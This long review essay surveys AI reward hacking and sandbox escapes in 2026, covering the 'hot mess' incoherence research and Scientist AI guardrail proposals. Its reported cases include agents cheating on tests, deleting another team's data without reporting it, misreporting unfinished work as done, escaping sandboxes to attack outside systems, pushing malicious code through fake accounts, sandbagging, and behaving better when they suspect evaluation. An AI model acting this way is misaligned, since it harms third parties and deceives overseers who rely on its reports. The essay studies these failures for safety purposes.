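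Rogero's review found conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more. The company behind the coding tool Cursor reported that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, found the same overall trend, except among Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, found that more capable models cheated less.

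Rogero is more confident that cheating has become more sophisticated. In tests in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the answers, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. Cheating this way required skill. It also required an accurate world prior, because a model that had never heard of the benchmark could not have recognised it.

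The clearest evidence against a steady rise comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that tests newly released models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The tracker covers 20 models, including these:

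| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Ability alone does not explain how often models cheat, since some of the newest and strongest models cheat less than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5's rate is 1.2% to 7.8%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Google's Gemini 4 models also cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although that comparison is less even because Flash is Google's lighter and cheaper line.

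Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them. It sells private evaluations to AI companies but pays for the public ones itself. The results fit UK AISI's view that training matters more than raw ability. They show how often models cheat on tasks of this difficulty, but the rate may be different on harder ones.

### When honest work is too hard

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or guessing an answer from nearby information. Simple changes to the environment reduced cheating by 88% (5.7 percentage points), which implies the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

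Some models rarely cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more often on harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution.

Cheating rates may fall across successive models because the models become more capable, even if their goals stay the same. Suppose two models care only about passing a test, and a shortcut works half the time. A weak model with a 20% chance of passing honestly takes the shortcut, while a strong model with a 90% chance does the work. On a harder task where its honest chance was also 20%, the strong model would take the shortcut too if it still worked half the time. The easier test therefore reveals the misaligned goal only in the weak model. Testing each model on tasks near its own limit would give a fairer comparison.

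UK AISI accidentally made one task beyond that limit impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but UK AISI says it might have got into less secure systems.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar pattern in everyday research. The author mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very hard projects that ran unsupervised for a long time. The models exaggerated their results, played down problems and stopped early while implying that they had finished. On the hardest tasks, they quite often cheated without making this clear. When the author asked whether a model had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

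Having another AI review the work helped only partly. Reviewers often missed cheating unless the author told them what to look for, and runs with cheating could look better than runs that made more progress. The author's impression is that models are improving faster at making work look good (the proxy, in terms of Goodhart's law) than at doing it.

The author doesn't think these models have coherent hostile goals, and attributes the behaviour to a jumble of habits that earned high scores in training. Anthropic's own reports had given the author a much better impression of the models. The evidence is one user's experiences, without counts, and the author says unusually hard tasks probably made the problems more common. The author saw about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks that are similarly hard relative to the models' abilities. The author thought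 it would very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

### Cheating that reached real people

Two incidents in July 2026 show how access and ability can turn a small flaw into a serious one. In one, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the usual cybersecurity safeguards disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

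In the other incident, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped a sandbox (a closed test environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Rogero adds that agents had already been exploiting an internal OpenAI system for over two months. After a crash, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and continued training, but the agents found another way to communicate within days.

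As far as anyone can tell, the agents' only goal was a better test score. A weak model with the same goal might write a false answer into its code. These agents did more harm, attacking another company, because they were more competent and their environment was not secure enough to stop them.

An inaccurate prior about the world may also have contributed to the UK incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. If the model sincerely believed this, knowing more about its situation might have prevented the attack.

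However, it also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The false belief therefore can't be the whole cause, and in some runs it may have been an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

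### Better goals or better recognition of tests

Later Claude models behaved much better in a related test. In November 2026, Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while the newer and more capable Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported that month.

However, the newer model may have known what the test was for. In the work behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Dung's argument about situational awareness applies here, because a better world prior makes a model better at telling when people are watching it.

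Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a model breaks rules 3% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, its measured rate is

0.96 × 3% + 0.04 × 40% ≈ 4.5%

If it is suspicious in only 10% of its real work, its rate of rule-breaking across all its real work is about 36%. A model that breaks rules 4.5% of the time in both tests and real work would get the same test result, so the two can't be told apart by their scores. Because the model is suspicious in nearly every test case, there are also few cases from which to estimate what it does when it isn't suspicious.

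Still, a model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave better. Mythos 5 also suspected that its surroundings were artificial, and this seems to have made it less careful. A model may break rules if it concludes that nobody real can be hurt, or follow them if it concludes that someone is grading its restraint. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't explain why Mythos 5.2 did so much better than Mythos 5. Something in Mythos 5.2's training must have changed how it responds to that suspicion.

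Either better goals or learning that graders penalise this kind of rule-breaking would produce that change, and Højmark and colleagues warn that the two can look identical while a grader is watching. Training a reward-seeking model against misbehaviour may only correct its beliefs about what earns a reward. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated.

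The evidence suggests that training improved the models' behaviour in tests, but it is much less clear that it improved their goals. Gray Swan's results help a little to settle this, because tidying up shared storage resembles ordinary work more than an alignment test does. An experiment that changed only a model's belief about whether anyone was grading it would help more. Højmark and colleagues have shown that researchers can change such beliefs.

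Models also still misunderstand tests. The news site Forkast describes an Apollo Research test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In about 70% of the samples where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the test, it was completely wrong about what the test measured, and this inaccurate world prior made its strategy fail. A model with the same inclination and a better understanding of its evaluators would have been harder to catch.

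UK AISI reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. This makes a low rate of detected cheating less reassuring, because the tests depend on someone noticing it.

### Limits and delays in autumn 2026

After the July incident, UK AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests and strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring. These changes restrict what a model can reach, and they work even if its goals are bad.

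OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release.

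Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes models more capable, which limits how quickly one model can help build the next.

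The training delay may have little direct effect on the pace of AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Most of the benefit would have to come from whatever Anthropic manages to fix during the six weeks.

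## Whether the failures of more capable models are systematic or random

A cheating rate measures how often a model breaks rules, but not whether the violations serve a consistent aim. A model that cheats in one run out of ten may have a stable goal that honest work usually satisfies, or it may be erratic. People who fear a competent misaligned agent assume that it will err in the same direction run after run. An erratic agent can cause accidents, but it is less likely to carry out a long plan against its developers.

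This question is mainly about the behaviour prior. A language model starts out as a predictor of text, and its developers then have to train it to pursue a goal. Researchers can try to measure how consistently it pursues one after that training.

### The hot mess theory

In a 2023 essay, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He considers an agent coherent if its behaviour consistently serves a well-defined goal. He pointed out that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their objectives and sabotage their own plans.

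Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey of scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organisations and machine learning models. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell either group his hypothesis. The coherence group judged, among other things, how well a single fixed utility function would explain each entity's behaviour. Kosoy's formula for goal-directedness is an attempt to define precisely what this group judged by feel.

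The more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. This was true of living creatures, organisations and machine learning models separately. At the same judged intelligence, the models seemed far less coherent than living creatures.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that people may also mistake actions they don't understand for incoherent ones. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that puzzle us. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reader similarly argued that simple behaviour is easier to describe as maximising something. A ball rolling downhill, for example, minimises its potential energy. The reader added that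 this doesn't make complicated behaviour less dangerous.

Sohl-Dickstein also conceded that an agent could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He suggested that, roughly,

effective capability = total capability × share of it applied coherently

Suppose one agent has a total capability of 100 and applies half of it coherently, so its effective capability is 50. A successor with a total capability of 300 applies only 30% of it coherently, but its effective capability is still higher, at 90. Under the hot mess theory, the risk from a wrong goal therefore falls only if coherence falls faster than total capability rises, and the survey didn't measure either rate.

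### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace these rankings with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. The researchers then calculated

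error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

The score for a set of questions is the total variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose two models estimate how many days a repair will take, and the right answer is 10. Each model gives one of two answers with equal probability.

| | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
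|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 11 or 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Model B | 9 or 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The models are equally inaccurate, but model B is much easier to improve. Averaging 16 independent answers divides the variance by 16 but doesn't change the bias, so model B's error falls from 5 to 1.25, while model A's falls only from 5 to about 4.06.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this formula based on KL divergence. A version based on squared error gave similar results. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times, but Hägele and colleagues kept the same model and varied only the random sampling of its answers and sometimes the worked examples in its prompt.

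### Longer reasoning

The main experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general knowledge questions (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being shut down. The researchers collected at least 30 responses to each question or task. For the 500 software tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

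Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning and, on the software tasks, with the number of actions. On those tasks, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence but had the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at any given length, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly. Hägele and colleagues call the result for long tasks their most robust finding.

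Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers split the responses to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer and shorter responses were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer ones were substantially more varied. The same was true of software attempts with more actions.

This comparison controls for difficulty but doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variation. Some wrong answers may need a long argument to seem plausible. If a short argument can support only two of the four options and a long one can support any of them, longer responses will vary more whoever writes them. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget instead slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget lets a model go back and correct itself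 more often.

When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a safety question about being disconnected, it switched between the two options on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer much about a model's goals from a single answer, such as the one GPT-4o gave Thorstad about tumours.

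### Larger models

The effect of model size is much less clear. To compare sizes, Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them and treated the group with the longest reasoning as the hardest.

| Setting | Error-incoherence as size increases |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Falls |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU questions | Stays level or rises, with a noisy trend |
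| Qwen3, hardest GPQA questions | Tends to rise |
| Gemma 3, hardest MMLU questions | Rises |
| Llama 3, hardest MMLU questions | Does not rise |
| Small networks trained to imitate an optimiser | Rises |

A larger model can have higher error-incoherence and still behave less randomly overall, because error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2 on hard questions, while a large one has 0.1 for each. Error-incoherence rises from 33% to 50%, even though variance halves and total error falls by two thirds. The Qwen3 results on hard questions followed this pattern. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

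The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell in most of the experiments on size. It adds that larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions, and it dismisses the upward trends for Qwen3 as noise. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance of evidence depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He counted the survey and the small networks as two clear cases in which incoherence rises with intelligence, and the language models as one mixed case.

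The mixed case deserves the most weight because it is the only one of the three that measures language models directly. It supports the claim that size alone doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, but not the hot mess theory's stronger claim that intelligence makes agents less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein similarly describes the relationship as complex, and expects errors to become more incoherent mainly because smarter models will take on longer tasks.

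### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues used small networks to test whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. They wrote a simple optimiser that moves in small steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function with four variables. They recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

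As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective before they learned to sustain a long sequence of actions. The smallest networks eventually lost the path and stalled, which limited their variance. Each network always chose its most likely next step, so the variance comes from different starting points, whereas for the language models it comes from repeated attempts at the same task.

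The critic objects that bias due to a lack of ability differs from bias due to a tendency to pursue something else. A network that stalls halfway down the bowl has a large bias, but it isn't pursuing another goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the distinction confused him, since a lack of ability can also cause a tendency. But the distinction matters for judging risk, because greater ability would correct the first kind of bias but not a wrong goal. Dung's crude chess program, which loses consistently, would have a large bias of the first kind.

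The experiment is therefore weak evidence about misaligned goals. But it does show that a network can learn an objective before it can pursue it reliably, at least when every training example demonstrates that objective perfectly.

### What "incoherent" means

Much of the criticism concerns the word "incoherent", which normally describes someone whose thoughts or plans don't fit together. The critic points out that, by the paper's definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, even though it hardly ever makes a serious mistake. The critic sees no reason why such a model couldn't coherently pursue goals that people oppose.

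Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model. He considered the second model much safer than one with the same error but more bias, because any unintended goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and change over time. That would be reassuring if the variation came from changing goals, but the formula doesn't show whether it does.

*From drift to hot mess failures* separates three properties that people call coherence. A model can get similar results when it repeats a task, avoid contradicting itself within one attempt, or keep pursuing an objective over time. The experiments measure only the first, but people who fear misaligned agents are mostly worried about the third.

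An agent can vary its actions a great deal while pursuing one objective. Suppose the outage agent loosens the alarm thresholds in one run, deletes entries from the log in another and disconnects the logging system in a third. Different equipment fails each time, so a researcher who records the failures will find high variance. Another who records the number of logged outages will find zero every time and see the agent as completely consistent.

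Rare harm also looks incoherent by definition. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, and never doing it counts as correct, then with squared errors

error = p, bias² = p², variance = p × (1 − p)

and error-incoherence is 1 − p. Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of UK AISI's exercise, which gives an error-incoherence of 79%. A model that deliberately sabotaged one run in 100 would score 99%, however well it had planned the sabotage.

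The critic also says that the paper "basically assumes away" models that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted, so it would show up as bias. He is right about a deceptive model that acts the same way in every run. But one that waits for a rare opportunity would score as mostly incoherent, and one that recognises tests might not show any harmful behaviour during them.

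### What the revision changed

One of the paper's authors agreed that the term "incoherence" in *The Hot Mess of AI* had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description. The revised paper calls its measure "error-incoherence", but the abstract on the conference page still calls it "incoherence". The revised abstract keeps the disputed statement that larger models are more incoherent in several settings.

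The accompanying blog post changed more. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for it, saying he and his colleagues had written it much more hastily than the paper and that parts were sloppy. The first version called language models "dynamical systems, not optimizers", which the new version softens by adding "natively". The new version also calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where the first called them "evidence". It acknowledges that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can show about hidden goals.

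### Different causes of random failure

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that the measure combines three kinds of failure that need different remedies. An agent may read an important warning early in a task and lose track of it thousands of words later. It may never look for the warning, even though a single question would have revealed it. Or it may understand the situation but do the wrong thing because of a flaw in its values.

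The author proposes a test to tell these causes apart. Researchers would rerun failed attempts, restating the warning just before the harmful decision. If the agent then behaves well, it had lost track of the warning. In the remaining cases, they would prompt the agent to look for more information before acting. Failures that persist after both changes would suggest that the agent's values are flawed. The author expects lost information to explain most of the incoherence and flawed values to explain the least, but hasn't run the test.

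The first two failures come from what the agent knows at the moment it acts, and only the third comes from its goal. If the author's guess is right, better memory and more careful checking would prevent most of these accidents. The same improvements would also make an agent with a wrong goal more competent.

### Selection for long tasks

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny fraction of all systems that change over time optimise one fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect a model to become one without considerable effort. The critic replied that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that almost every useful property takes hard work to achieve.

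AI companies are working to build agents that can finish long projects, and researchers have built tests for this ability. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has language models run a simulated vending machine business, where they order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. Each task is simple, but a run can take more than 20 million tokens, and the benchmark tests whether the agent's decisions remain coherent throughout.

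Suppose a job takes 500 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes less than 1% of its jobs, while one that does so 99.9% of the time finishes about 61%. Customers will pay much more for the second agent, but the same reliability would also let it complete a 500-step plan that nobody wanted.

Sohl-Dickstein responds to the objection that his result contradicts the industry's progress by saying that companies work to reduce total error and have little reason to care how much of it is bias or variance. He expects models to get better at what they were trained to do, and asks what their remaining failures will look like. This answers the objection, since variance can fall while its share of the error rises. But the concern about competence remains, because an agent's ability to complete a long plan depends on how often it makes errors, not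 on what share of them are random.

His 2023 essay also gives a reason to expect selection to make agents more coherent. He suggested that living creatures seem more coherent than models because evolution keeps extra intelligence only if it helps them survive and reproduce. Companies may have a similar effect if they keep only the agents that use their intelligence to complete their tasks. He wrote that intelligence and coherence rising together would be a warning sign of the more frightening kind of misalignment.

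### What follows for safety work

If most failures are random, AI safety becomes more like preventing industrial accidents. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Independent checks work well against this kind of failure. Suppose each copy of a model approves a harmful action 5% of the time at random. If two copies have to agree, the rate falls to 0.25%. But if every copy approves the action in the same 5% of situations, a second copy doesn't help.

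How to test a model also depends on whether its failures are random or systematic. If a model fails at random in 5% of its attempts at a task, 100 attempts will almost certainly reveal the problem. If it always fails in 5% of situations and never in the others, repeating one safe situation 100 times won't reveal the problem. To find systematic failures, testers need a wide variety of situations, including some that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

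Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging helps with random errors. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. However, averaging can't fix an action that an agent can't undo, such as deleting a database, so checks have to come before such actions, as *From drift to hot mess failures* recommends.

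Bias requires different remedies, and Hägele and colleagues divide it into two parts. One is the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective. The other is the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second gap was not significant in their own tasks, since a science question has a right answer. They worry that if the training objective is flawed, the second gap will come to dominate as models become more capable and the other errors disappear.

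The repair in the earlier example takes 10 days. If the company trains its models on records in which engineers always added two days, the training objective is to answer 12.

| | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 13 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 64% |
| Later model | 12 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 6% |

The later model is much more accurate, but almost all of its remaining error comes from the flawed objective. More training on the same records won't correct that error, and neither will asking more copies of the model.

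Hägele and colleagues conclude that reward hacking and badly specified goals deserve relatively more attention than models that perfectly pursue goals nobody trained them to have. Their results therefore offer little reassurance about agents like the traffic controller that parked its cars on the ramp, because it did exactly what it was rewarded for. The later model is plainly better when the task is a harmless estimate of repair times. But if a flawed objective leads to a harmful plan, lower variance means the agent carries out that plan more reliably. A company that tracks only total error would see a large improvement and might relax its checks just as the remaining failures became consistent.

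## Scientist AI, a proposal for accurate beliefs without goals

Better training can remove an agent's random errors but leave it reliably pursuing a flawed goal. One response is to build a system that has accurate beliefs but no goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a group designing such a system, called Scientist AI. Its only task is to estimate how likely things are, so its designers want its world prior to be as good as possible.

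### Why remove the goal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that capability raises both the likelihood and the severity of harm from a misaligned agent. Harm is more likely because an agent can escape human control only if it is good enough at things like hacking and deception, and because a better planner is more likely to exploit gaps in its goal. It is more severe because an escaped agent that can design weapons or control robots can do more damage.

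The paper's main example is reward tampering, in which an agent takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward. The paper compares this to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does tricks for its trainer, but the adult bear realises that it can take the fish. An AI agent's reward is a number in a computer's memory. A simple agent may learn only that finishing tasks leads to reward, while one that understands its training can see that overwriting the number would give it the maximum reward at every step. That agent would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off or correcting the number.

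Bengio and colleagues think an agent would be correct to draw this conclusion from its past rewards, so an accurate world prior contributes to the failure as much as good planning does. The argument assumes that training produces an agent that wants reward itself. The experiments on reward-seeking in o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can push models toward wanting reward, but not that reward becomes their only goal.

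Leaving out the rewards would not remove the danger, because a language model learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text, and those people have goals of their own, want to survive and sometimes lie. In that case, the danger comes from the behaviour prior.

### A system that only answers questions

According to Bengio and colleagues, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances, which are the actions available to it. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it can only report probabilities.

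Scientist AI has two parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights them much as AIXI weights its environments. The inference machine uses these weighted theories to answer questions. To estimate how likely a blackout is if someone loosens the alarm thresholds, it takes a weighted average of the probabilities under each theory. AIXI would then choose the action with the highest expected reward, but Scientist AI only outputs the probability.

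Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much easier than working out the consequences. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large neural network. Once the world model has good theories, it can generate as many practice examples for the inference machine as computing power allows. More computing power should then bring the answer to each question closer to the one probability that is correct given the data and the prior, which may still be misleading. In a reward maximiser, more computing power instead improves its ability to exploit a flawed reward.

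### Keeping several theories alive

Scientist AI is meant to keep multiple explanations that fit the data equally well, whereas ordinary training often settles on one. If two explanations are equally plausible and only one predicts that an action is harmful, a system that has kept only the other will confidently predict that the action is safe.

This matters most when the system serves as a guardrail, checking another agent's proposed actions and blocking those that are too risky. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to block an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts serious harm. The same applies to ambiguous safety instructions, where the uncertainty is about what people want and so involves the preference prior.

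Suppose the outage agent proposes to loosen the thresholds on one machine, and the guardrail has two theories about the alarms.

| Theory | Share of belief | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| All the alarms are false | 90% | 0% |
| One machine in five really is overheating | 10% | 20% |
| Average | | 2% |

If the limit is 5%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action, while one that uses the most worrying plausible theory blocks it. Using the average is reasonable because, if the guardrail's beliefs are calibrated, about 2% of decisions like this one will end in harm across many unrelated cases. But if the second theory is right, loosening the thresholds on ten machines has an 89% chance of causing harm at least once.

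The cautious guardrail is also less sensitive to errors in the weights. If the evidence justified giving the second theory half the weight, the average should have been 10%, so 2% is a fivefold underestimate. The cautious guardrail gives 20% with either weight.

### What the cautious guardrail can guarantee

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out when such a guardrail is reliable. They assumed that one of a set of theories is correct, but nobody knows which. The highest harm estimate among the theories must be at least as high as the correct theory's estimate. But a guardrail that used every theory this way would block almost everything, so it has to drop implausible theories without dropping the correct one.

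Like the pessimistic imitator, the guardrail drops any theory that has less than a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. In the example, the second theory has a tenth of the total, so the guardrail keeps it if α is 0.1 or less.

The main theorem covers data of any kind, including data that depends on the agent's earlier actions. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

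true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory the guardrail keeps

This works because the true theory's probability rarely falls far. Unlucky data can lower it for a while, but the chance that it ever drops below a twentieth of its starting value is at most one in 20.

The guarantee needs a much smaller α than the example does. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and the designers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005. Any theory with 0.05% of the belief can then block an action. With α at 0.1, the guardrail blocks the action in the example, but the theorem gives less than 80% confidence even if the true theory had a prior probability of 50%.

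Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't require selecting which theories to keep. It multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, takes the largest product and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example, this gives 0.02 ÷ 0.0005, or 40, which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed 1.

A third result applies if the observations are independent draws from a source that never changes. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm never underestimates the true risk. In the example, the products are 0 and 0.02, so the guardrail would use the second theory's 20%. But the proof doesn't determine how much data is enough, and an agent's observations usually don't meet the condition because its actions change what it sees next.

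Another difficulty is that the guardrail learns about harm from records. One theory may predict when harm happens, and another when someone records it. They make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so we can't tell from the data which is right. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories. It can then block an agent's first attempt to delete entries from the outage log, provided the right theory counts tampering as harm. If tampering succeeds once, the false records become evidence for the wrong theory.

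### A test with exploding slot machines

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues tests these guardrails on a simple game. An agent chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns. Each machine has some of ten possible features, and each feature adds either 0 or 1 to the average payout, so there are 1,024 possible theories about which features matter. If a payout goes above a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most rewarding machines are also the most dangerous.

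In 10,000 games at each setting, a guardrail with a very small α blocked almost every action, so few games ended in explosions but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, and sometimes did worse, with both lower rewards and more explosions.

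These results are discouraging for the cautious guardrail, but the test favoured averaging. The researchers chose the true theory at random from the 1,024, and the agent started by giving each equal weight, so its prior was exactly right. Caution should help most when the prior is wrong, which the experiment did not test.

The test also shows why a limit on the risk of each action can be too loose. An agent that takes a 10% risk on every turn has a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 turns.

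### An agent that plans for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with similar caution that has a goal. Like AIXI, the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. But instead of averaging over environments, it considers only the most probable ones, adding them until the total probability it assigns them exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those environments.

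Suppose the outage agent assigns 90% probability to an environment where loosening the thresholds scores 0.9, and 10% to one where it scores 0. Repairing scores 0.6 in both. Loosening averages 0.81, so AIXI would loosen the thresholds. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 has to consider both environments. The worst score is 0 for loosening and 0.6 for repairing, so it repairs. With β at 0.85, it would consider only the first environment and loosen the thresholds.

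Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so, like Mentee, it has a mentor who can choose actions for it. At each step, it uses Thompson sampling to draw a model of the environment and a model of the mentor, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero whatever it does. Cohen and Hutter prove that, like Mentee, it does at least as well as the mentor in the long run and defers less and less often.

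Their safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a citywide blackout. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by an action of its own is at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (prior weight of the trap for E)

The trap is an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until E happens and then never gives reward again. AIXI's dogmatic prior relied on a similar trap but had to give it about 99% of the weight. The pessimistic agent only needs to include the trap among the environments it considers, and then causing E has a worst-case reward of zero.

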